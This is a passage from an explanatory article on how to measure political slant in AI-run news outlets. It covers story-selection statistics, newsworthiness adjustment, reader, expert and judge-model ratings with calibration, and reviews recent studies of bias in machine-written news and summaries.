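The day's choices are therefore compatible with a strong tilt against the government, no tilt, or a modest tilt in its favour. If the agent kept the same rates for ten days, the interval would narrow to 0.48–0.80, which excludes 1.

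That calculation treats each item as a separate decision, but 30 of the items might be about one bridge collapse. It is better to group the items by event first. The researcher can also calculate the interval by resampling whole days. To do this, the researcher draws days at random from the log, allowing repeats, and recalculates the odds ratio. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

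We could not conclude any of this from the published stories alone. If the feed had contained 80 favourable and 120 unfavourable stories, the same 12 favourable and 18 unfavourable published stories would have been 15% of each group, and the odds ratio would have been 1.

### Allowing for newsworthiness

Perhaps the unfavourable stories were simply more important. Suppose the researcher divides the 200 stories into major and minor ones.

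| | Favourable stories run | Unfavourable stories run |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Minor | 9 of 90 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All | 12 of 100 (12%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The agent ran 30% of major stories and 10% of minor ones, whichever side they helped. It ran more unfavourable stories because more of the day's big stories were unfavourable. With finer measures of importance, a logistic regression can make the same adjustment:

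ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × *F* + *c* × *N*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent runs a story, *F* is 1 if the story is favourable and 0 if it isn't, and *N* is its newsworthiness. The adjusted odds ratio is exp(*b*).

The hard part is measuring newsworthiness, *N*. *The Media Bias Detector* lists relevance, impact, timeliness, prominence and proximity as the usual criteria for it. Some are easy to quantify, for example as the number of jobs affected, the money involved or the distance from the town. Counting how many other outlets ran the story is convenient, but it builds their slant into the measure.

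Adjusting for the agent's own importance score is a worse choice. If the agent underrates stories that favour the government, the score already includes its slant, and adjusting for the score will remove the slant the researcher is looking for. Swapping the mayor's party in an otherwise identical story avoids this problem, because both versions have the same jobs, money and distance.

### A slanted feed

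An agent's choices and the feed it chooses from can be slanted independently of each other. Suppose official records show 1,000 favourable and 1,000 unfavourable events over several weeks. The feed covers 900 of the favourable events but only 450 of the unfavourable ones, because ministries issue press releases about their successes. If the agent runs stories on 100 of each, its coverage matches the balance in the records, but it has picked unfavourable events from the feed at twice the rate of favourable ones.

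The agent's coverage is slanted against the government when compared with the feed, with an odds ratio of (100 / 800) / (100 / 350) ≈ 0.44, but balanced when compared with the official records. The agent may have corrected for the slant of the press releases, or it may have an opposite slant that cancels theirs. Researchers should publish both comparisons because the final mix of stories affects readers, while developers need to know which stage produced it.

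If logging starts at the feed, the log will omit stories that never reached it. Publishers that block crawlers can slant the feed, and so can the person who chooses its sources. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. They found that the AI tools journalists set up for their own research influence which sources and perspectives they see, and that published articles don't show what is missing. Most interviewees saw such gaps as technical problems that better prompts or models would fix. Developers who share that view may never check whether the gaps favour one side.

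### Topics that the rules exclude

Redazione Zero's charter bans its agents from choosing court stories, so counting those stories as rejected would attribute the charter's effect to the agents. But leaving them out of the analysis would hide the ban's political effect. Measuring the ban's effect and the agents' choices separately avoids both problems.

Suppose 30 of the 200 stories in the worked example are court stories that the charter forbids, and 24 of them are unfavourable to the government. The ban leaves 94 favourable and 76 unfavourable stories, which helps the government. From these, the agent still runs 12 and 18, so its odds ratio falls from 0.62 to (12 / 82) / (18 / 58) ≈ 0.47. The rule and the agent's choices pull in opposite directions, and including the banned stories in the pool made the agent look more even-handed than it was. (With an interval of about 0.21 to 1.05, this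 is still only one day's evidence.)

Evaluators should also check whether the system applies the rule consistently. A minister's resignation during a criminal investigation could count as politics or as court news. If the system classifies such stories as politics for one party's ministers and as court news for the other's, a politically neutral rule will produce slanted coverage.

### When a neutrality filter does the selecting

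Moj Kraj's rejected drafts would be especially useful to a researcher. According to Abu-Fadel's figures, 70 to 80 drafts a day fall below its threshold for publication, which depends partly on neutrality. The outlet could have run these articles, so a researcher could compare them directly with the ones it published.

A filter like this could remove slanted wording but also slant the choice of stories. *The Media Bias Detector* reports that GPT-4o tends to label articles supporting social justice movements as Democratic-leaning even when they neither endorse nor criticise a party. An annotator also noticed nonzero lean scores on articles unrelated to politics. A filter that scored drafts this way would reject some subjects more often than others, even if the agent wrote about them all impartially.

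Moj Kraj's filter may not have this flaw. To find out, a researcher could remove neutrality from the scoring formula, rank the day's drafts on the remaining factors and select the same number as before. Suppose the outlet published 25 drafts and the new ranking keeps 19 of them. The neutrality score caused the other six to be published in place of the six that now replace them. If five of the replacements criticise the government and only one of the dropped drafts does, the neutrality score favoured the government that day. At that rate, a month would produce about 180 swaps, enough to distinguish a consistent slant from an unusual day.

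## Using readers, experts and language models as judges

Counts of phrases, citations and stories largely miss framing. Two articles on the Harlow Creek wage vote can use the same terms and quote the same people while one focuses on menu prices and the other on rent. Scoring framing requires a judge to read the whole article. Researchers have used ordinary readers, experts and language models as judges. Language models in this role are called judge models.

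### Readers

Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) recruited online crowds to rate how favourable newspaper articles were to each party. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) also relied on ordinary readers, and found that Americans saw a left-wing slant in most major chatbots. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and removed the models' names from the answers. Then 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers, making 180,126 judgements, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

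Comparing two texts spares readers from having to agree on what a score such as −0.5 means. A standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A judged further left than B) = exp(*s*<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(*s*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>B</sub>)]

Suppose 100 readers each compare a different pair of articles, one by the Harlow Creek agent and the other by the county paper about the same event. If 60 readers find the agent's article further left, the agent's score is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher than the paper's, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to 0.81. Comparisons give only differences between outlets, so a researcher who wants a zero point must also ask readers whether each article leans at all.

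In Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), respondents saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second strongest in the models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises them as unbiased. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest.

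Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are the stronger evidence, because partisans tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against their own side. This tendency, called the hostile media effect, could explain the Republicans' ratings but not the Democrats'. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) describes the effect as robust across topics and countries.

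When Westwood and his colleagues also instructed the models to take a neutral stance, the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "sides". Respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. Any publisher could add a similar instruction to a news agent, but these ratings don't show whether the answers became fairer or only sounded more cautious. Calling an established fact "complex" would make a news article worse, and Hall himself says that some matters of fact may have to outweigh perceptions of slant.

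Readers can notice a missing argument if they already know the debate. When an Alibaba model's answer argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning deterrence or victims' families, respondents rated it as left-leaning. But hardly anyone in Harlow Creek would notice that an article left out a university study they had never heard of.

Ratings can also reflect a source's reputation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, after warning some of them that its training data favoured the other party. The model and its instructions were the same for everyone, yet the warned participants were more likely to call ChatGPT biased afterwards. The strongest warning also reduced the conversation's effect on participants' beliefs by 28%. Readers who rate an agent's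 articles therefore shouldn't see the outlet's name or know that an AI system wrote them.

An agent's average rating also depends on the mix of readers. Suppose Republicans rate an agent at −0.8 and Democrats rate it at −0.2. Its average is −0.50 in a sample with equal numbers of each, but −0.38 if 70% of the readers are Democrats. Publishing the two parties' ratings separately avoids this problem.

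### Experts

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts write the standards for judging AI systems' answers to questions about the news. As in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, the standards came from interviews with senior experts, including journalists and intelligence professionals. Subject specialists then applied them independently, and the team revised the wording until the specialists' agreement stopped improving. A senior expert settled the remaining disagreements.

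The standards cover source quality, factual accuracy and neutrality. To judge neutrality, an expert first classifies the user's prompt, for example as factual, loaded or normative, because the rules depend on the type. An answer to a loaded question should correct the false premise without overcorrecting, and an answer to a normative question should balance the competing positions. Answers that fail then get a label of left, right or no clear direction.

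Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on its direction, using answers that hadn't been used to develop the rules. They agreed much less, at 0.39, on whether individual claims were true. Most of those disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, such as how much evidence a claim about "most states" needs. So neutrality isn't necessarily harder to judge consistently than accuracy if the rules are detailed enough.

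Judge models then applied the rules to the answers that four AI models gave to 3,135 prompts in May 2026.

| Model | Answers that passed on neutrality | Answers with no false claims | Source quality (0–100) | Lean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 to 1 left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 to 1 left |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 to 1 left |
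| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 to 1 right |

The lean ratio counts only answers that failed on neutrality and had a clear direction. Among these answers, Claude gave 12.7 that leaned left for every one that leaned right. More than four fifths of its answers passed, so they don't count toward the ratio.

An agent can have a high ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning failures even if it rarely fails. Suppose two agents each write 1,000 articles. Agent A fails 20 times, with 18 articles leaning left and 2 right, so its ratio is 9 to 1. Agent B fails 300 times, with 200 articles leaning left and 100 right, so its ratio is 2 to 1. Yet B has 100 more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, while A has 16 more. Relabelling just one of A's two right-leaning articles as left-leaning would also more than double its ratio, to 19 to 1.

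The difference between the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning answers is a better summary than their ratio. If every failure had a clear direction, this difference would be 17.8% × (12.7 − 1) / (12.7 + 1) ≈ 15 percentage points to the left for Claude and about 18 points to the right for Grok. Some failures have no clear direction, so these are upper limits, but Grok may well have had the larger overall tilt despite having the lowest ratio.

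Readers in 2025 rated xAI's models among the most left-leaning, whereas Grok was rated right-leaning under the expert rules in 2026. The model may have changed, or the rules may penalise things that readers don't notice. We can't tell from these two studies, because they tested different versions of the model with different questions.

The NewsBench rules would need rewriting for news agents. Their first step is to classify the user's prompt, but a news article isn't a response to one. They also cover only the American left and right. The full flowcharts are proprietary, so an outside researcher can't apply them to Redazione Zero or any other news agent.

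### Language models

Paying experts to read every article an agent publishes is too expensive, so researchers usually have a judge model label most of them. The model's prompt should define each label and the reference point, give examples, and leave out the outlet's name, which the model may associate with a political side.

Small changes to a prompt can alter the labels a language model gives. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had GPT-4 label 60 news items as left, centre or right, once with a one-sentence explanation and once with a three-point one. Eight items received different labels, perhaps because of the longer reasoning or by chance.

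Calibration means adjusting the judge until it agrees with human labels. Wilde and colleagues started with about 300 answers that experts had rated for neutrality. They compared the judge's verdicts with the experts', identified the kinds of answer on which the two disagreed, and used an AI coding agent to help revise the judge's instructions. Because the revised instructions can fit the quirks of those particular answers, they tested the final judge on about 160 new ones, known as a held-out test set.

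On that set, the neutrality judge had an average F1 score of 0.85, where 1 would mean no missed or false verdicts. The judge of political direction did worse, with 0.73 on about 100 answers. These are good results, but errors on this scale can badly distort an estimate of how often an agent produces slanted articles. Suppose a judge flags 85% of slanted articles and wrongly flags 15% of balanced ones. If 10% of an agent's articles are slanted, the judge will flag

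0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

and most of the flagged articles will be balanced. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 10%

This works only if the error rates apply to the articles being judged. Rates measured on chatbots' answers or human journalism may not hold for an agent's news reports.

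Without calibration, judge models can do much worse. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a few examples, then had them label 12,000 news articles, divided equally among left, centre and right. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only (0.48 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.22.

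The commercial models labelled far too many articles as centrist. A judge that did the same would score a slanted agent close to zero. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that other models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Those models also recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A researcher needs to know which errors a particular judge makes in order to correct for them.

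Some of the disagreement in Kennedy and colleagues' test may come from the reference labels, which nearly always match the publisher's reputation even though articles from one publisher vary widely. But this probably isn't the main reason, because two trained annotators in Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues' study matched the publishers' labels on 90% and 82% of the study's 60 items. The comparison is rough, since those items were short extracts from a different collection. In Dutta and colleagues' study, GPT-4o came close to human ratings of television news segments, which shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the material and the scale.

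### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers use judge models to test their own products. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October 2025, the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers of four OpenAI models, including its own, from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

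- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. All the models were less objective when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. But that figure covers all responses, most of which aren't about politics, so it gives little idea of how often political answers are biased.

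Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had given both sides equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and it agreed with Claude 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But most pairs passed, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

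The disagreements are more informative. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap was in the scores for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was polite but never dealt with the request, or one side's answer was clearly more persuasive. Similarly, a grader that looks mainly at tone may call news coverage even-handed when an agent reports one party's proposal in detail and says only that the other party's is "controversial".

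Neither company tested news articles or story selection, and OpenAI explicitly left out web search and the choice of sources. A model's good result is therefore only weak evidence that a news agent built on it is free of slant. Anthropic's method is easier to adapt, because swapping the parties in an agent's source material would produce similar pairs for a judge to compare.

### The US federal purchasing rule

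In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That December, Reuters' *US to mandate AI vendors measure political bias for federal sales* (2025) reported that companies would have to measure political bias to sell their chatbots to agencies.

The White House budget office's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, technical documentation, help for users and a way to report biased outputs. An agency may request more information, including the results of bias tests, if it thinks it needs more assurance. The memo suggests testing pairs of political prompts but doesn't prescribe a test, a judge or a passing score. Hickok (2026) criticised it in *Lawfare* for letting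 vendors evaluate themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have applied the policy differently. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to run documented bias tests, including paired prompts where feasible, and to check compliance every year. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's October 2026 guidance provides templates that each branch can adapt.

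The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has a new clause that mostly drops the earlier term "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests for bias. Agencies could then get results that don't depend on a vendor's choice of test, but they would still have to choose a judge.

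None of these rules applies to news outlets. A small publisher that relies on a vendor's bias results should find out which test the vendor used and which model did the grading.

### When the same model family writes, checks and rates

Suppose the Harlow Creek agent writes 100 drafts, 30 of which lean left. Its outlet filters them with a model from the same family, which detects and removes 10 of the 30. A researcher then rates the 90 published articles with another model from that family. If this model misses the same left-leaning articles as the filter, it detects no slant, although 20 of the 90 articles (22%) lean left. A judge that could detect 25 of the original 30 would detect at least 15 of these 20.

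The filter and the judge would share the same errors, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. The problem is worse if the outlet revises its filter until the researcher's judge gives a passing score, because the score then measures how well the outlet has fitted its filter to the judge.

Wilde and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge neutrality and GPT-5.4 to judge direction, although they were also testing models from both families. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since GPT-5.4 gave ChatGPT the most lopsided ratio of the four. But the Claude judge put Claude less than one percentage point behind the top-ranked system, a gap far too small to interpret when the judge is from the same family as a model it is scoring.

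Kennedy and colleagues' second experiment depends even more on one judge. They had models summarise 1,000 articles with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro labelled all the summaries, including its own, although it had matched the reference labels only weakly in the first experiment (κ = 0.205). It recognised 85% of the left-leaning summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 61% of the right-leaning ones. Because Gemini was the only judge, the results cannot show whether Claude wrote weaker right-leaning summaries or Gemini was worse at recognising them.

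A judge from another company isn't necessarily independent. The commercial models in the first experiment, except DeepSeek's, agreed with one another much more than with the reference labels. They probably share some errors, because companies train them on similar text with similar methods.

Models can also overrate their own corrections. In a study published in May 2026, Feroz and Kunst had a language model replace emotive words in opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal channel, then showed 179 Republicans a mixture of original and edited headlines. The edits had no effect on how trustworthy or complete these readers found the headlines, or on their willingness to consider the views expressed. But six OpenAI models that answered the same questions in the role of conservative readers all predicted clear improvements.

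A second experiment changed the framing as well as the words. Real conservatives then trusted the headlines more, and liberals didn't trust them less. The models predicted the direction of the conservatives' response fairly well but overstated some of the effects, and three of them wrongly predicted that liberals would object. An outlet that has its agents neutralise their own articles could therefore measure an improvement that no reader notices, especially if the agents change only the wording. (The experiments used opinion headlines, so the effects on news reports may differ.)

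Westwood and his colleagues likewise found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. Simulated readers cost less than a survey but can't yet replace one.

Human judges don't provide an independent check on a model if they see its answer first. In Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues' main study, 124 participants labelled three news items each, then saw GPT-4's labels with explanations and relabelled the items. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4 matched the publisher's label. Participants who saw detailed explanations had about three times the odds of changing their answer as those who saw brief ones.

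### Safeguards

The most useful protection is a random sample of the agent's own articles that people rate without seeing any model's verdict. The raters should include both conservatives and liberals, and they shouldn't know who wrote each article. The researcher can then correct the judge's average:

corrected average = judge's average for all articles + average of (human rating − judge's rating) in the sample

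Suppose a judge gives an agent's 600 articles an average rating of −0.05, which looks neutral. In a random sample of 100, human ratings average −0.20 and the judge's ratings average −0.06. The correction is −0.14, so the corrected average is −0.19. If the differences between human and judge ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, the correction alone has a margin of error of about 0.14. The result is imprecise but suggests a slant that the judge's ratings did not show.

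Test articles with a known slant can show whether a judge treats both sides alike. People should write the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each report, because if a model wrote them, a weak score for the right-leaning version could reflect the model's writing rather than the judge's bias. If human readers find the two versions equally slanted but the judge scores the left-leaning ones −2 and the right-leaning ones +0.5, its scores for the agent's articles need correcting before use.

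The judge should come from a different model family from the agent and its filter, and the outlet shouldn't have access to the judge's prompt or the held-out articles. Two or more judges help if their errors differ. In Kennedy and colleagues' test, the open-weight models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 agreed less with the commercial models and with each other. They were also less accurate than the best commercial models, so they are more useful for exposing disagreements than for settling them. Articles on which the judges disagree are good candidates for extra human ratings, as long as the researcher keeps those ratings out of the random sample.

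Changing the judge can make an agent's slant appear to change. If a provider updates the judge model in June, an agent may appear to move left that month even though its articles haven't changed. Having the new version rate the old human-rated articles will reveal the shift. A researcher who runs a downloaded model can avoid the problem by keeping the same copy.

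## What tests of machine-written news articles have found

Researchers have mostly tested machine-written news in the laboratory, by giving a model some material, asking for an article and scoring the result. Models that wrote from short descriptions or lists of opinions tended to lean left, some much more than others. Models that summarised a finished article usually kept its slant or reduced it.

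### Writing from a short description

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, built an early collection of matched human and machine articles. They took 2,100 newspaper articles, 300 each on politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and sport. Each had a short description written by a journalist or editor. Nine models turned each description into an article of about 250 words three times, once with no political instruction, once as a left-wing news article and once as a right-wing one. This produced 56,700 machine-written articles.

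Two trained classifiers estimated how likely each article was to be left-wing or right-wing, and the score is the difference from the human original:

alignment = P(right) − P(left)

shift = alignment of the machine article − alignment of the human article

Suppose a classifier gives a human article a 0.40 probability of being right-wing and 0.30 of being left-wing, and gives the machine version 0.25 and 0.45. Subtracting the left-wing probability from the right-wing one gives alignments of +0.10 and −0.20, so the shift from the human article to the machine version is −0.30, a move to the left. Comparing the two alignments this way removes any error that the classifier makes equally on both texts.

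On average, the machine articles were to the left of the human ones, even without a political instruction. The gap was largest for GPT-4, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. Models also followed the left-wing instruction more fully than the right-wing one, and the right-wing instruction brought most of them only to about the centre. The four base models leaned left only slightly and didn't respond consistently to the instructions. Rozado found a similar difference in wording between base and post-trained models. But post-training doesn't always produce a tilt, since Gemma Instruct wrote mostly neutral articles whatever its instructions.

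Trhlik and Stenetorp gave the base models the opening of a document to continue but gave the post-trained models a direct instruction, so some of the difference between their results could come from the prompts.

A bigger weakness is that the two classifiers were right only about 50% and 55% of the time when choosing between left, centre and right. One tended to err to the left and the other to the right, so Trhlik and Stenetorp averaged them. They also repeated the analysis with five language models as judges, which were 41% to 56% accurate, and found the same general pattern. Random errors would make a real shift harder to detect rather than create a false one. But if the classifiers labelled the models' writing style as left-wing, every machine-written article would seem to move left.

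The sports articles offer a check on the measurements, because a match report leaves little room for politics. Averaged over all the classifiers and judges, sports articles shifted least, as they should. In the language-model judges' scores alone, however, sports articles moved furthest left when the instruction was left-wing. That result is hard to believe and is a reason to distrust these judges' finer distinctions.

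The shift was similar for articles that began with descriptions from Fox News and from the *New York Daily News*, which have opposing political leanings. The models therefore seem to have shifted each story by a similar amount instead of moving them all to the same position. If news agents do this too, an agent that rewrites a right-leaning article could produce a balanced one by accident.

### Writing from a list of opinions

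The Harlow Creek agent would have comments from both sides for its story on the wage vote. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) tested how models use such material by giving them ten first-person statements on one of 31 subjects, attributed to people with names from Alex and Brian to Julia. The ratio of left-wing to right-wing statements was 1:9, 3:7, 5:5, 7:3 or 9:1, and the statements were either all blunt or all indirect. Each of the seven models wrote five articles for every combination of subject, ratio and style, for a total of 10,850.

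GPT-4o scored each article by adding up points. The headline and the overall narrative each count −2 if left-leaning, 0 if neutral and +2 if right-leaning. Each person whose quotation matches their original view counts −1 if they are on the left and +1 if they are on the right. A quotation that reverses someone's view counts −3 if it moves them left and +3 if it moves them right. An article is left-leaning if its total is below zero, right-leaning if above zero and neutral only if exactly zero.

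By this measure, 51% of the articles leaned left, 43% leaned right and 6% were neutral. Even when the statements were evenly divided, only 11% of articles were neutral on average.

The shortage of neutral articles is weak evidence about ordinary news writing, because the prompt described the model as a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage". The scoring also makes neutral results rarer, because the headline and narrative always contribute even numbers and each quoted person contributes an odd one. An article that quotes an odd number of people can therefore never total zero, the neutral score. For example, a story with a neutral headline and narrative that accurately quotes two dishwashers and one restaurant owner would score −1 and count as left-leaning.

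The direction of the lean is better evidence, since the prompt invited bias towards either side.

| Model | Left / neutral / right articles | Minority gap (percentage points) | Reversed quotations that moved left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 963 / 47 / 540 | 25 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 798 / 172 / 580 | 16 | 56% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 795 / 60 / 695 | 7 | 54% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 738 / 173 / 639 | 6 | 53% |
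| Qwen2.5-72B | 760 / 77 / 713 | 4 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 753 / 77 / 720 | 3 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 766 / 51 / 733 | −1 | 52% |

All seven models wrote more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, but the first two account for two thirds of the combined surplus of left-leaning articles. GPT-4o's surplus is 33 articles, and a model with no lean would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The two Qwen models' surpluses could easily be due to chance as well. Yoo and Shin report significant bias in every model, but their test compares the counts with an equal three-way split, and the shortage of neutral articles alone is enough to produce that result.

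The minority gap is the share of left-leaning articles when most statements came from the right, minus the share of right-leaning articles when most came from the left. A positive gap means that a model's articles leaned toward the minority side more often when that side was the left. The gap is clear for DeepSeek's model, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Small, and borderline for Mixtral. For the other three models, the two shares were about equal.

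In every model's articles, about a third of quotations (33% to 38%) reversed the speaker's view, although the prompt required exact quotes to be verbatim. A published article with such quotations would be false as well as slanted, and a fact-checker who has the original comments should catch it. The rate might be lower under normal instructions, because the prompt also allowed the models to rewrite statements to suit their stance. GPT-4o labelled the quotations, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people on 150 articles. However, all 150 were about immigration and came from one model.

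Before the writing task, Yoo and Shin asked each model to choose between left-wing and right-wing statements. GPT-4o chose the left-wing one in 98% of 1,116 comparisons, yet its articles were almost evenly divided. A model's answers to political questions can therefore be a poor guide to the slant of the articles it writes from other people's material.

### Summarising finished articles

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the feature that summarises web pages in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They collected one summary from each browser for 13,777 political articles, 41,331 summaries in total. The articles came from 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right.

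In the average summary, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the rest. In 90 summaries examined more closely, most problems were loose wording or added background, and few were inventions.

GPT-5.2 rated the slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. The summary was less slanted than the original for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. Because roughly 70% of slanted articles did not get a more neutral summary, a news agent that condenses other outlets' work will probably pass on much of their slant.

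The browsers treated the parties differently. On average, they gave neutral summaries to 41% of the 835 articles favourable to Republicans and 23% of the 4,203 unfavourable ones. Unfavourable articles outnumbered favourable ones by 5.0 to 1 overall, and by about 6.6 to 1 among those whose summaries kept their stance. But the summaries neutralised about 950 unfavourable articles and about 340 favourable ones, so Republicans got less negative coverage overall. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the original articles express their stances. For example, criticism based on reported facts, such as an indictment, may be more likely to remain in a summary than warm adjectives.

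Some of the apparent reduction in slant may come from rating errors. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels a neutral article as slanted, it may well label the summary correctly, and the study would count this as a reduction. GPT-5.2's slant ratings matched a human annotator's 80% of the time on a sample of 25 articles and their summaries. Having GPT-5.2 also rate a close paraphrase of each article would show how much of the reduction comes from such errors.

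The sample also leaves out the right-wing sites Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise them. If a news agent's tools refused the same sites, its choice of sources would be slanted even if its summaries were neutral.

Kennedy and colleagues also found that summaries tend to shift towards the political centre. When they told models to summarise articles faithfully, the commercial models' summaries had the same political label as the original at most 44% of the time. Across all the instructions they tested, most summaries whose label differed from the original's were labelled centrist. Part of this shift may come from Gemini 3 Pro, which assigned the labels and also labels too many human-written articles as centrist.

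News agents often combine several articles, and the results for that task are less reassuring. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on merging left, centre and right articles about the same event. The merged summaries under-represented the centrist articles and over-represented the partisan ones. Prompting for fairness helped some models but not others, and the largest models were often less fair than mid-sized ones. Some of these results rely on a classifier that was trained on whole articles but used to label single sentences, so it may have mislabelled many of them.

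### Why the findings are compatible

Trhlik and Stenetorp's models wrote articles averaging about 1,800 characters from descriptions of at most 500, so they had to supply most of each article themselves, including the consequences mentioned and the people quoted. A browser, by contrast, starts with the complete article and mostly removes material, so the model has fewer chances to add its own slant.

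The studies also measured slant differently. Trhlik and Stenetorp measured whether articles moved left or right of the human version, while Xia and colleagues counted how often slant moved closer to zero. Summaries can be less slanted than the original articles and still be further left on average. Suppose three articles score −2, 0 and +2, where negative scores lean left, and their summaries score −1, 0 and 0. The average distance from zero falls from 1.33 to 0.33, but the average score moves left from 0 to −0.33. Edge shows signs of this pattern, since it reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones.

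Newer models may also be more neutral. The browser summaries date from February and March 2026, while the models that wrote from descriptions and opinions were from 2025 or earlier. None of these studies gave both tasks to the same models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models' age.

An agent-run outlet may both summarise and write from descriptions. Turning a long meeting transcript into an article, as Daily News does, is close to summarising. Expanding a two-sentence press release into a full story is closer to writing from a description, which leaves more room for the model's own slant. It would make sense to score the two groups separately.

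### A pipeline that scores its own corrections

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a public demonstration that turns Reddit discussions into news articles and corrects them for bias. A user picks a thread, and GPT-4o identifies its main topics and generates arguments for and against each. The system summarises each side, merges the two summaries and expands the result into an article. A separate classifier then flags sentences as biased, and another model rewrites them. If a rewritten sentence is still not neutral enough, a GPT model rewrites it again.

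Ghosh and colleagues report that rewriting reduced bias by 82% to 92%, depending on the rewriting model. They calculated this from the same classifier that flags the sentences:

bias reduction = (probability of bias before − probability after) / probability before

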